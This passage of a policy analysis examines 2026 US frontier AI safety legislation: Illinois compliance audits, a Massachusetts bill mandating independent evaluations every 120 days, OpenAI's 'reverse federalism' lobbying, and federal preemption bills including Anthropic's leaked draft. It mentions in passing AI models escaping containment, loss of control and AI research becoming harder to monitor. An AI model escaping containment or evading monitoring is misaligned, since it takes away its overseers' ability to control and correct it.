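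The audits could raise rivals' costs, but a fixed cost of that size is unlikely to drive out even a developer that has just reached $500 million in revenue. The audits also do not delay releases. They may be hardest on Anthropic, because its detailed framework takes longer to check and contains more commitments it could break. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI's later request to strengthen SB 53 might hinder competitors, and the audits might too. But this argument would be more convincing if the audits applied to smaller companies or required expensive tests.

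Capitol News Illinois reports that late amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. They clarified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit would contain and how confidential information would be protected. It is unclear which changes Anthropic requested. Clearer qualifications probably strengthened the law, since the Senate's Republican leader had complained that nothing in an earlier version would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. The confidentiality rules could make audits harder to carry out, but some protection is reasonable when outsiders handle information that competitors or hackers would want.

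Reputation and politics may have mattered most to OpenAI. The same week it disavowed the liability shield, it distanced itself from Leading the Future, the political network its president helps fund. Transformer suggested two explanations, which may both be true. OpenAI might have come to take the risks more seriously, or Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, might simply be "reading the room".

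### Reverse federalism

Lehane had a broader reason to support SB 315. Under a plan he calls "reverse federalism", states would create a national standard before Congress does. Large states would copy one another's laws until developers faced similar rules across enough of the country to amount to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. Lehane told Politico that California and New York were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the question was what kind of rules they would choose.

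His model was data privacy. While Congress failed to pass a national privacy law, technology lobbyists persuaded many states to adopt nearly identical ones. Privacy advocates widely saw these laws as gifts to the industry, mainly because they did not let people sue over violations. The three AI laws also leave the attorney general to enforce their main duties. Lehane said, however, that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time.

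Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that differing state laws would be hard to enforce, confuse consumers, and take money away from safety work, especially at startups. This is a good argument against laws that conflict or demand the same information in several formats, but a much weaker one against a law that only requires more. A developer can meet both California's 15-day deadline and Illinois's 72-hour one by reporting to every state within 72 hours, and Crowell & Moring advises clients that a single compliance program can cover all three states. The concern about startups is weak for now because the laws exempt nearly all of them, though Crowell & Moring cites a projection that the number of models above the computing threshold will pass 200 by 2030.

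The main criticism of a shared standard is that it can keep states from adopting stronger rules. If every state copies California, opponents of stronger protection will argue that it would break the pattern. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, made this argument in Illinois. He objected that audits violated the principle that the three states would be "all following the same framework", Capitol News Illinois reported. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that legislators had sought a common standard partly because industry lobbyists urged them to.

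Some evidence also suggests that companies helped to set the standard low. Politico reports that Lehane said OpenAI had particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors. Calvin said that OpenAI had pressed Hochul to align New York's law with California's. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions, and Lehane, as a lobbyist, has reasons to exaggerate his own influence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* goes further, concluding that AI companies are "dictating their own rules". That is too strong for Illinois, where the House voted 110 to 0 for mandatory audits over the trade groups' objections.

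The Illinois law shows that the model for state laws can become stricter. In July, a week after Pritzker signed SB 315, Lehane listed independent audits among the essential parts of the standard that other states should copy. A state that copies Illinois will therefore adopt a stronger law than one that copied California a year earlier.

But Lehane also wants the standard to stop there. He warned against "policy creep" and wrote that states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Federal agencies do have classified information and technical staff that states lack. But if other states followed his advice before Congress acted, audits would check whether developers kept their promises, and no state would require an independent evaluation of how dangerous the models are. Legislators in Massachusetts have proposed such a requirement.

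## Massachusetts: independent testing of models every 120 days

On July 24, 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill whose AI provisions go further than the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have to hire outside evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of their models at least every 120 days, and the evaluators would publish their findings. Anthropic supports the provisions, while OpenAI and Google oppose them. The House passed a version without the AI provisions, and the bill will expire if the two chambers don't agree on a final text by January 5, 2027.

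### From a study commission to mandatory evaluations

The AI provisions are a small part of a $575.4 million borrowing package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Senators started from the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178*, which mostly copied the three-state template. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same maximum penalties as New York and Illinois. It set up a commission to study outside checks but did not require them.

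Senator Rush's amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), replaced the commission with three duties for large developers. The first is a public risk report, updated at least every 180 days, on how dangerous the developer's models remain after its safeguards. The report must give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. It must also cover models used only internally if they are materially more capable than any the developer has released. The second is a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, and the third is the independent evaluation.

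| | Illinois compliance audit | Massachusetts independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer follow the law and its own framework? | How dangerous are the models, given their safeguards? |
| Minimum frequency | Yearly | Every 120 days |
| Access | Unredacted documents | Unredacted documents, the most capable models, and reasonable answers to questions |
| Who publishes the report | The developer | The evaluator |

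The evaluators would also assess how far a model could automate AI research, and whether this would increase the model's risks or make them harder to monitor. They would review the developer's latest risk report and state whether they disagreed with it or found its redactions inappropriate. A vague framework makes an Illinois audit easy to pass, but it wouldn't help a developer much in Massachusetts, because the evaluators would assess the danger themselves.

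The bill would also require developers to report any theft of model weights, and any loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. California's SB 53 covers these events only when they cause death or injury. A repeat of the attack on Hugging Face might therefore be reportable in Massachusetts.

### How often, and from when

The bill's text requires developers to hire outside organizations to evaluate their models every 120 days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026) instead describes the bill as allowing these evaluations.

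The text sets two schedules that don't fit together well. A developer must hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, and must have an evaluation at least every 120 days. If it publishes a risk report every 180 days and evaluators start and finish their work within the following month, those evaluations would be at least 150 days apart. The developer would need another one in between, making about four a year. It could reduce that to three by publishing a risk report every 120 days.

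The start dates conflict too. The amendment moved the start of the whole AI chapter to July 1, 2027, but it starts the audits and evaluations on January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to publish standards for evaluators, so the first evaluations might happen before those standards exist.

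Developers would normally choose and pay their evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose their funding and other work for the developer to the attorney general. It also bars evaluators from depending financially on the developer, which could be hard for a small organization that earned most of its income from evaluating one company several times a year. The bill calls for the attorney general to provide or arrange other funding, but only if legislators appropriate the money.

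### What would follow from a bad evaluation

Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the state could not use the test findings to halt AI development. The text of the legislation supports this, since it gives no official the power to block a release and doesn't require developers to fix the problems evaluators find. If evaluators found a model dangerous, its developer could publish a link to the report and continue selling the model.

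The amendment also left the penalty clause unchanged. That clause covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken promises made in a framework, but doesn't expressly mention failing to hire an evaluator. The attorney general might argue that a missing evaluation report counts as a missing document.

A bad evaluation could still hurt the developer. Customers and journalists could read it, and people harmed by the model could use it in court as evidence that the developer knew about the risk. This would be a stronger incentive than SB 53 provides, because the developer would not control the report's contents.

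### OpenAI's and Google's objections

OpenAI set out its objections in letters to the legislators negotiating the bill. The letters are dated August 18 and 19, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). OpenAI asked Massachusetts to consider yearly audits like those in Illinois and warned that "fragmented oversight" nationwide would be an "unhappy result", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Google also opposes the provisions, but its reasons are less clear.

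OpenAI's most specific warning was that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the risks that worry legislators. A delay of a few weeks could do serious harm by leaving defenders without a tool while attackers used other models, but the text does not require an evaluation before a release. A developer could release a new model the day after one evaluation ended, and the next might not finish for 120 days. The evaluator would then have up to 30 days to publish its report, so the public might wait five months for an independent assessment of the model.

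Delays could still happen indirectly. A developer might hold a model back until evaluators had seen it, because a bad report after release would be more embarrassing. The evaluators might also take up the time of the safety staff who prepare releases. OpenAI's concern would be much stronger if the final bill required evaluations before release.

Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audits to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The evaluations would be far more intrusive, as he suggests, but customers can keep using a model while evaluators test it, unlike a car with its engine in pieces. His comparison also makes the Illinois audits sound stricter than they are, because the auditors mostly check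 whether a developer kept its own promises, not whether it met a standard set by the state, as a car inspector would.

Fowler also said that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." The Massachusetts amendment would add a duty without contradicting other states' laws, so it would cause little confusion at first. Fowler's argument would become stronger if several states required separate evaluations on different schedules. States could avoid this by accepting one another's evaluations, but the amendment leaves open whether an evaluation for another state would count.

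### Anthropic's state-by-state approach

Anthropic calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Ryan reports that Anthropic wants states to adopt stricter rules as long as there is no federal standard. Its recent endorsements follow that pattern. In 2025 it supported SB 53, which had no outside check. In May 2026 it supported the Illinois law, which included compliance audits, and two months later it praised the Massachusetts bill, which included independent evaluations. OpenAI also relies on the states in its "reverse federalism" strategy, but it asks them to copy one another's laws, while Anthropic wants new laws to add requirements.

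Brian Peters, Anthropic's head of North American government affairs, defended the provisions at an Axios event in Boston that Anthropic sponsored. He said that "AI companies should not be grading their own homework" and that the government "needs to have the power to step in" when a company's safety claims prove false (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). The Massachusetts bill doesn't give the government that power. In 2024, Anthropic objected to letting California judge a company's precautions before any harm occurred, so Peters's remark suggests that the company has become more willing to accept government intervention. The bill itself is more consistent with the 2024 position, because private evaluators would judge the precautions and their judgment would have no direct legal force.

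Two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, also support the provisions. State Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored them, said at the same event that AI legislation should not be the states' job, but that they would continue until Congress passed a law.

### What outside evaluation the companies already arrange

The Massachusetts bill is a good test of whether a company will still support a rule that requires more than it already does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already let outsiders test some of their models, but mostly on terms the companies negotiate themselves.

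Anthropic's existing practice is the closest to what the Massachusetts bill would require. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, weakened its commitment to pause but also introduced public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The bill's risk reports closely resemble these, so requiring them would add little to what Anthropic had already promised. The bill's evaluations would add more, because they would make outside review compulsory, put it on a fixed schedule and extend it to every type of catastrophic risk.

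OpenAI uses private evaluators as well as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning but required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. Under the Massachusetts bill, a developer could protect trade secrets and security details but could not veto the report. OpenAI was the only developer in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of models.

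Google DeepMind reports its testing in less detail than the other two, so it would probably have to change its public reporting more than they would. Meta and xAI, which the index graded lower, would have to make larger changes still.

The bill therefore requires more than Anthropic already does, though the gap is larger for its rivals. Anthropic's support for it is better evidence of sincerity than its endorsement of SB 53 was, because Anthropic would be giving up control over what outsiders publish about its models. But supporting the bill also carried fairly little risk, since the House had passed its own version without any AI provisions. OpenAI's support for disclosure laws did not extend to this bill. It had accepted audits in Illinois, which were also new to it, but those check only compliance.

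### Whose costs would rise

No one has published a reliable price for these evaluations. As an illustration, if each cost $2 million, half in fees and half in the developer's own staff time and computing power, four a year would cost $8 million. That is about 0.01% of revenue for a company with $65 billion and 1.6% for one with $500 million. If the true cost were five times higher, the smaller company would pay 8% of its revenue, which could discourage it from growing past the threshold.

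Independent testing is a fixed cost, like writing a framework, so Anthropic would gain from it only if a competitor left the market or competed less hard. The bill is a poor way to make Google do either, because Google can afford evaluations more easily than almost anyone.

Anthropic could gain more from the published findings. If evaluators judged its models safer than OpenAI's, cautious business customers might switch. This would be a commercial motive, but Anthropic would benefit only if it did well in evaluations that it doesn't control, and the findings would also help any competitor that did better.

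A shortage of evaluators might raise costs for all developers. Brookings estimated that SB 53, which has the same thresholds as the Massachusetts bill, covers five to eight companies. At three or four evaluations each, they would need 15 to 32 evaluations a year. Few organizations can do this work now. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of relying on evaluators. Large developers could reserve the best evaluators early, leaving a company that had just passed $500 million in revenue to wait or pay more. The bill would let a developer divide the work among several evaluators, so small specialist groups could take part.

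### The California bills that OpenAI endorsed

OpenAI does support some outside assessment. It endorsed four California bills on September 9, 2026, according to *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026), an AI-written article on the site Forkast. SB 813 and AB 1405 dealt with AI auditing, SB 1119 with child safety, and AB 1864 with biological threats.

Newsom signed the two auditing bills the same day (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 sets criteria for the state to designate independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may perform the audits the law covers.

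Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* and Nair's description of SB 813 as mandatory. Moses explains that SB 813 is voluntary and that an audit under it would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability if someone later sued it over harm. OpenAI thus supported a voluntary system that might help it in court. This protection is much weaker than the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444, because a court could still find a careless developer liable after a good audit.

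OpenAI's support for California's SB 813 and AB 1405 also weakens its argument that the Massachusetts bill would fragment regulation. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills on similar grounds, because they would create a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing. The main difference between the bills is that the Massachusetts one would make evaluations compulsory and frequent.

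But OpenAI did support some new duties. Two days after its second letter to Massachusetts, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. In its September 9 statement, it also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. It seems willing to accept binding rules on some subjects, but would rather have the federal government decide how dangerous a model is.

OpenAI wants federal rules that cover only the top laboratories and exempt startups and open-weight models. Nair sees this as a "regulatory moat", but the exemption would spare most smaller competitors the cost of complying.

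California may yet require something closer to the Massachusetts evaluations. In September, Newsom ordered recommendations, due by November 16, on mandatory verification, auditors who work inside AI companies, and "kill switches" for shutting models down. Any new requirement would probably still need a vote of the legislature.

### The negotiations in Massachusetts

The House passed its economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 on July 8, before the Senate added the AI provisions to its own version. On July 30, each chamber appointed three members to a conference committee to negotiate a single text (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Finegold is one of the Senate's three, so the provisions have a defender in the talks. But the committee could drop the AI provisions to get agreement on the housing and business measures that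 make up most of the package.

Governor Maura Healey would also have to sign the result. She left AI safeguards out of her original proposal and has been trying to attract AI companies to the state and keep its startups from leaving.

In mid-November, House majority leader Michael Moran said he did not expect legislators to finish all 13 bills then in negotiations (Lisinski 2026, *Lower your expectations*). The economic development bill was still in talks on December 3. The House's chief negotiator, Representative Michlewitz, said that some of the 12 remaining bills might fail, while his Senate counterpart, Senator Rodrigues, was optimistic. If the economic development bill isn't finished by January 5, supporters of the evaluations will need a new bill in the next session.

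## Federal bills that would replace the state laws

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws, so a single federal act could undo the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Congress had not passed any frontier AI law by December 4, 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both told it what they wanted in place of the state laws. A company that wants weak rules has more to gain in Congress than in any one state, because a federal law can also stop the other states from acting.

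### What supporters of the state laws want from Congress

The safety groups that campaigned for the state laws want Congress to set a minimum and let states require more. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other organizations made three main demands: that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards; that independent evaluations of advanced models be mandatory; and that Congress not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

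The companies disagree. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the duties that the three states share and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Anthropic said on June 10 that Congress should not block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares these positions with those of other developers. Google proposed that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded, government-supervised body before a major release. Meta rejected any review before release and argued that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month.

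In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The moratorium would have overridden state laws and offered nothing in return. Since then, legislators who want preemption have had to offer some federal regulation in exchange.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

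Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious proposal. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Legislators circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill.

The draft copied much of SB 53, including its 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents. It also went beyond the state laws in several ways:

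- Large developers would have hired a licensed outside auditor every six months. The auditor would have judged whether their precautions were adequate, as well as whether they complied.
- The Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks.
- Developers would have had to report some dangerous incidents even if nobody was hurt.
- Each day of a violation would have counted separately, with a fine of up to $1 million a day. A developer that left its framework unpublished for 30 days could have owed $30 million.

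The draft exempted small developers, those with $50 million or less in yearly revenue, from even the light duties that the states impose on every frontier developer.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, thought this draft was the best federal framework proposed so far. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argued that federal agencies could write detailed rules for auditors, which Illinois lacks the staff and expertise to do. He expected that without such rules, auditors would compete for business by causing developers as little trouble as possible. He also thought minimum standards could improve frameworks like xAI's, which he called "barebones". But he noted that the draft did not clearly require developers to fix the problems auditors found.

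Bullock's main objection was to the draft's preemption clause, which for three years would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. It defined development broadly enough to include training, fine-tuning and safety tests before release. He expected courts to look at what a state law did in practice, so a law about the use of chatbots might also be overridden if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models. He thought the clause would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The clause would also have stopped states from passing stronger laws through 2029, while the risks were growing. He concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, although he would have accepted a trade that overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk.

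On July 23, Obernolte introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Each version has treated state laws differently.

| Version | Date | What would happen to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | June 4, 2026 | Overridden for three years if they specifically regulate AI development |
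| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | July 23, 2026 | Frontier AI laws overridden, but child safety and some other laws kept |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | By December 4, 2026 | Stronger state laws kept |

The July version addressed part of Bullock's objection by leaving laws on other subjects in place. It would still have overridden the three states' disclosure laws, and probably the independent evaluations that the Massachusetts Senate approved a day later.

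Neither version advanced far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, released in early June, called for a federal law based on the three state laws, with yearly compliance audits, incident reports, security for model weights and whistleblower protections. It also proposed that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before release. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks. A federal law of this kind was the last step of the "reverse federalism" that OpenAI was promoting in the states.

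OpenAI asked for much less protection in this proposal than it had a year earlier. In March 2025, it suggested that companies that volunteered for federal testing should receive "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier models, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In 2026, it accepted mandatory evaluations and no longer asked for general immunity from lawsuits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the plan could be the "Minimum Viable Deal" if the details were good.

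In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not have blocked a release, and that a developer could have released its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore have given the public little protection. Khan also warns that Congress can end state laws in a day, while methods for measuring some of the risks may take years to develop. The state laws could then be gone before the federal system worked. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until an equivalent federal one was ready.

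OpenAI has said openly that it wants a ceiling on state rules. But in its September 9 statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company said it expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if it would have written the legislation differently. That is consistent with both concern about safety and a wish for one predictable regulator.

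### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had asked for stronger federal powers than OpenAI had. In an essay published on June 10, Amodei wrote that the release of the most capable models "should be blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). The company's Advanced AI Framework, published the same day, proposed how the government could do this.

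On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was weaker than the positions the company had taken in public, as Hashim (2026) explained in the Transformer newsletter article *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

| Subject | What Anthropic had said publicly | The leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Detailed rules to keep them independent, including random assignment | Evaluators certify themselves |
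| Dangerous models | The government should be able to block them | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| State laws | Override them only with a strong federal law | Override state frontier laws and stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks |
| Changing the rules | Regulators should be able to update them | The Commerce Department can never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |

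The draft required evaluations but set no standards for evaluators. Bullock said they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He had made the same criticism of the Illinois audits, but Illinois at least requires auditors to have demonstrated competence.

The Commerce Department would have had to make its own detailed case in court to block a model, separate from anything an evaluator had found. Judges often give some weight to an agency's technical judgment, but under the draft, they would have had to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. They would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not require judges to consider the harm of leaving the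 model available. The omission may matter less than he suggests, because the department's whole case would be about that harm. The lack of deference is the bigger problem, since few judges could assess on their own how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it limited state courts as well as state legislatures. For example, California's attorney general might have been unable to ask a court to suspend a model because of the risk of a catastrophe, however strong the evidence.

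The ban on new standards is the hardest part of the draft to reconcile with what Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53. Hashim also notes that Anthropic's Jack Clark had recently said that AI might improve itself without human help within a year. Under the draft, only Congress could have strengthened the rules, and it had not yet passed any.

The draft was weaker in some respects, but Hashim thought it improved on the July FRONTIER Act in its rules on companies' security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

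### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics on X. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see what the Advanced AI Framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He then addressed four criticisms.

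Cimino said that any override of state laws should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and made only in exchange for a stronger national policy. The draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and preserved their ordinary liability law. Anthropic would revise it to clarify that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit other regulation. Mowshowitz replied that the draft fell short of the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had always set as its condition for preemption.

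**Blocking models.** Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can when a workplace or a chemical is dangerous, but also wanted safeguards against abuse of such a large power. He accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and defend its decision in court soon afterward. He also pointed out that federal workplace safety law already lets a court issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer, so Cimino's comparison supports a faster procedure.

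The disagreement is partly about whether it would be worse to block a safe model or to allow a dangerous one. Blocking a safe model for two weeks could cost its developer a great deal of money, but a court could end the block, while no court could reverse a catastrophe. A short emergency block with quick review by a judge would address both concerns better than the draft did.

**Risk thresholds.** Critics thought the draft defined catastrophic risk too narrowly. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the definition from California's SB 53, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it. The defense is fair, since the safety groups had supported SB 53 with that definition. But the draft came after the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown how much the California law could miss.

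Cimino also addressed the complaint that regulators could not change the rules. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the remaining problems. Those proposals would not have helped if Congress had passed the draft first, because states could no longer have filled the gap.

### Fear of the executive branch

Hashim and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile government. On June 12, two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that suspended Fable 5, formally by barring foreign nationals from using it. Bullock criticized the department for using powers not designed for AI and denying the company due process. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk, according to TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power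 to block dangerous AI deployments*.

The timing supports this explanation. Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block models. Just afterward, the government blocked one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic then wrote a draft that added legal protections to that power. A company whose model had been blocked could reasonably want a judge to check the officials responsible, and that check would protect its competitors too.

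But fear of Washington explains only part of the draft. Cimino said the new procedure would not replace export controls, so the government could still have repeated the June order. That fear also does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why states should lose the power to suspend a model. No state had done anything like what the Commerce Department did. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to want predictable rules and few interruptions to its sales.

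### Smaller rivals and shared standards

Smaller developers worried instead that the largest companies would write the rules for everyone. In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow the advance of the most capable models. OpenAI said it would work with other frontier laboratories on common safety standards, "with or without government support".

Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, was among the competitors that objected, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. It published a post on who gets to define the rules for AI. Cohere has also argued that concentrated control of AI is dangerous. When it signed an open letter in favor of open-weight models, it said that unless the people who use AI control it, it becomes "another piece of tech oligarchy control" (BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). In June, after the US government restricted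 foreign access to Anthropic's models, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Fortune (2026) that "centralized dependence on a single entity is a structural risk", because a customer can suddenly lose access.

The same reasoning applies to safety standards. If a few leading companies decide which tests count and how much monitoring is enough, they may choose methods that suit their own models and budgets. An exemption would spare a smaller company the cost at first, but once it grew, it would face rules it had no say in. Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument, since buyers who worry about depending on American laboratories might choose Cohere instead, but that interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

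OpenAI's September statement says that federal requirements should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and should not entrench those companies, and that public standards would replace the rules the laboratories now set for themselves. The statement is convincing that the large laboratories would pay, but less convincing that they would not write the standards, particularly if the industry started writing them without the government. Khan adds that OpenAI never defined the threshold at which its proposed duties would begin. She compares the audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" for a startup about to reach the frontier.

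Cooperation among the leading developers also raises an antitrust problem. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects companies that lobby together for a law, but not companies that privately agree to delay their products. Such an agreement could reduce the risk of an accident, or it could let the companies compete less and charge more, as in a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust law may discourage even useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) adds that policymakers already have the tools to solve this problem.

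If that is right, developers do not need a broad exemption. Regulators could approve shared testing and warnings about dangerous incidents, since these do little to reduce competition, and scrutinize agreements on release dates much more closely. A slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage if it bound every developer, but if it bound only the leaders, it would at least give companies like Cohere time to catch up.

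### The break with safety advocates

Anthropic and the safety groups had both supported SB 53 and were still on the same side in Massachusetts. The leaked draft did not meet two of the three demands in the September letter, since it gave the government no power to set standards and overrode state laws. It only partly met the third, because it required evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves. The draft's critics included Alex Bores, whose congressional campaign had received support from a network funded by Anthropic. A few months earlier, Calvin had been much happier with OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits.

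On November 18, the Center for AI Safety organized a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center's affiliated Action Fund had cosponsored SB 1047 and signed the September letter. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

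The statement mainly objected to what Anthropic was building, so it is not simply a judgment on the draft bill. Its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they probably signed for different reasons. But the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory depends on advocates and companies wanting the same text, and by November many advocates no longer trusted Anthropic to want the same things they did.

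### Weakening the rules or raising rivals' costs?

The draft fits capture that weakens rules much better than an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Self-certified evaluators would have made compliance cheaper for OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as well as for Anthropic, and the court procedure would have protected them all. A company trying to burden its competitors would have done better to keep the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors, or to require expensive tests that it could pass more easily than its competitors could. The draft was also closer to the proposals from Google and OpenAI than to Anthropic's own framework. Google wanted developers to certify themselves, and OpenAI proposed a federal evaluator that could not block a model.

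Anthropic's position is harder to interpret because it supported the Massachusetts evaluations, which its federal draft would probably have overridden. The two positions would be consistent if Anthropic regarded the draft only as a compromise that might pass. Cimino's remark about reluctant members of Congress supports this reading, and preemption may well have been necessary to win some Republican votes. But winning those votes did not obviously require self-certified evaluators, because Obernolte and another Republican, Scott Franklin, had already sponsored a bill with licensed ones.

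Like Philip Morris's internal documents, the draft is better evidence of what a company would accept than a public endorsement is. However, it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. It contained some stricter provisions, which a company interested only in weak rules would have had no reason to add. No legislator is known to have introduced the draft, and federal policy did not move toward it.

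If anything, the bills became stronger after the leak. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were before Congress on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would make it a true licensing law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

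Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican supporter. Trahan was still talking with Obernolte, who had not joined her revised bill. Legislators will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.
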